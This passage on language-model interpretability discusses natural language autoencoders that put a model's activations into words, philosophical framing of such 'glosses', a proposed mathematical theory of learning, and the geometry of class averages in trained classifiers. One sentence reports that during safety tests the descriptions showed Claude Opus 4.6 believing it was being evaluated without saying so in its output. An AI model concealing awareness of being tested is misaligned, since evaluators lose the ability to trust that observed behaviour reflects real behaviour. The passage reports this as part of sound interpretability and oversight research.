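Anthropic's tools also provide a different kind of explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe the original model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close. During safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

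In Egan's terms, such a description is a gloss, and it needn't identify any function the model computes. But the investigators need the gloss here, and they have no mathematical description of the same activity that could replace it. The descriptions also need independent checks, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main examples using other methods.

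Simon and colleagues are still ambitious about mathematics, but they expect it to succeed in a theory of how networks learn. They compare this theory to physics and see mechanistic interpretability as more like biology. The theory would mainly describe broad statistics of training, and they say it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

A mathematical pattern inside a network can be easy to recognize without explaining what the network does. When an image classifier finishes training, the pictures in each class produce nearly the same activity in its last hidden layer, and the averages for the different classes are evenly spread. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, is −1/(C − 1). This pattern appears in many different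 classifiers, but it doesn't help anyone predict which pictures a classifier will label as dogs, because the arrangement is the same however people divide the pictures into classes.
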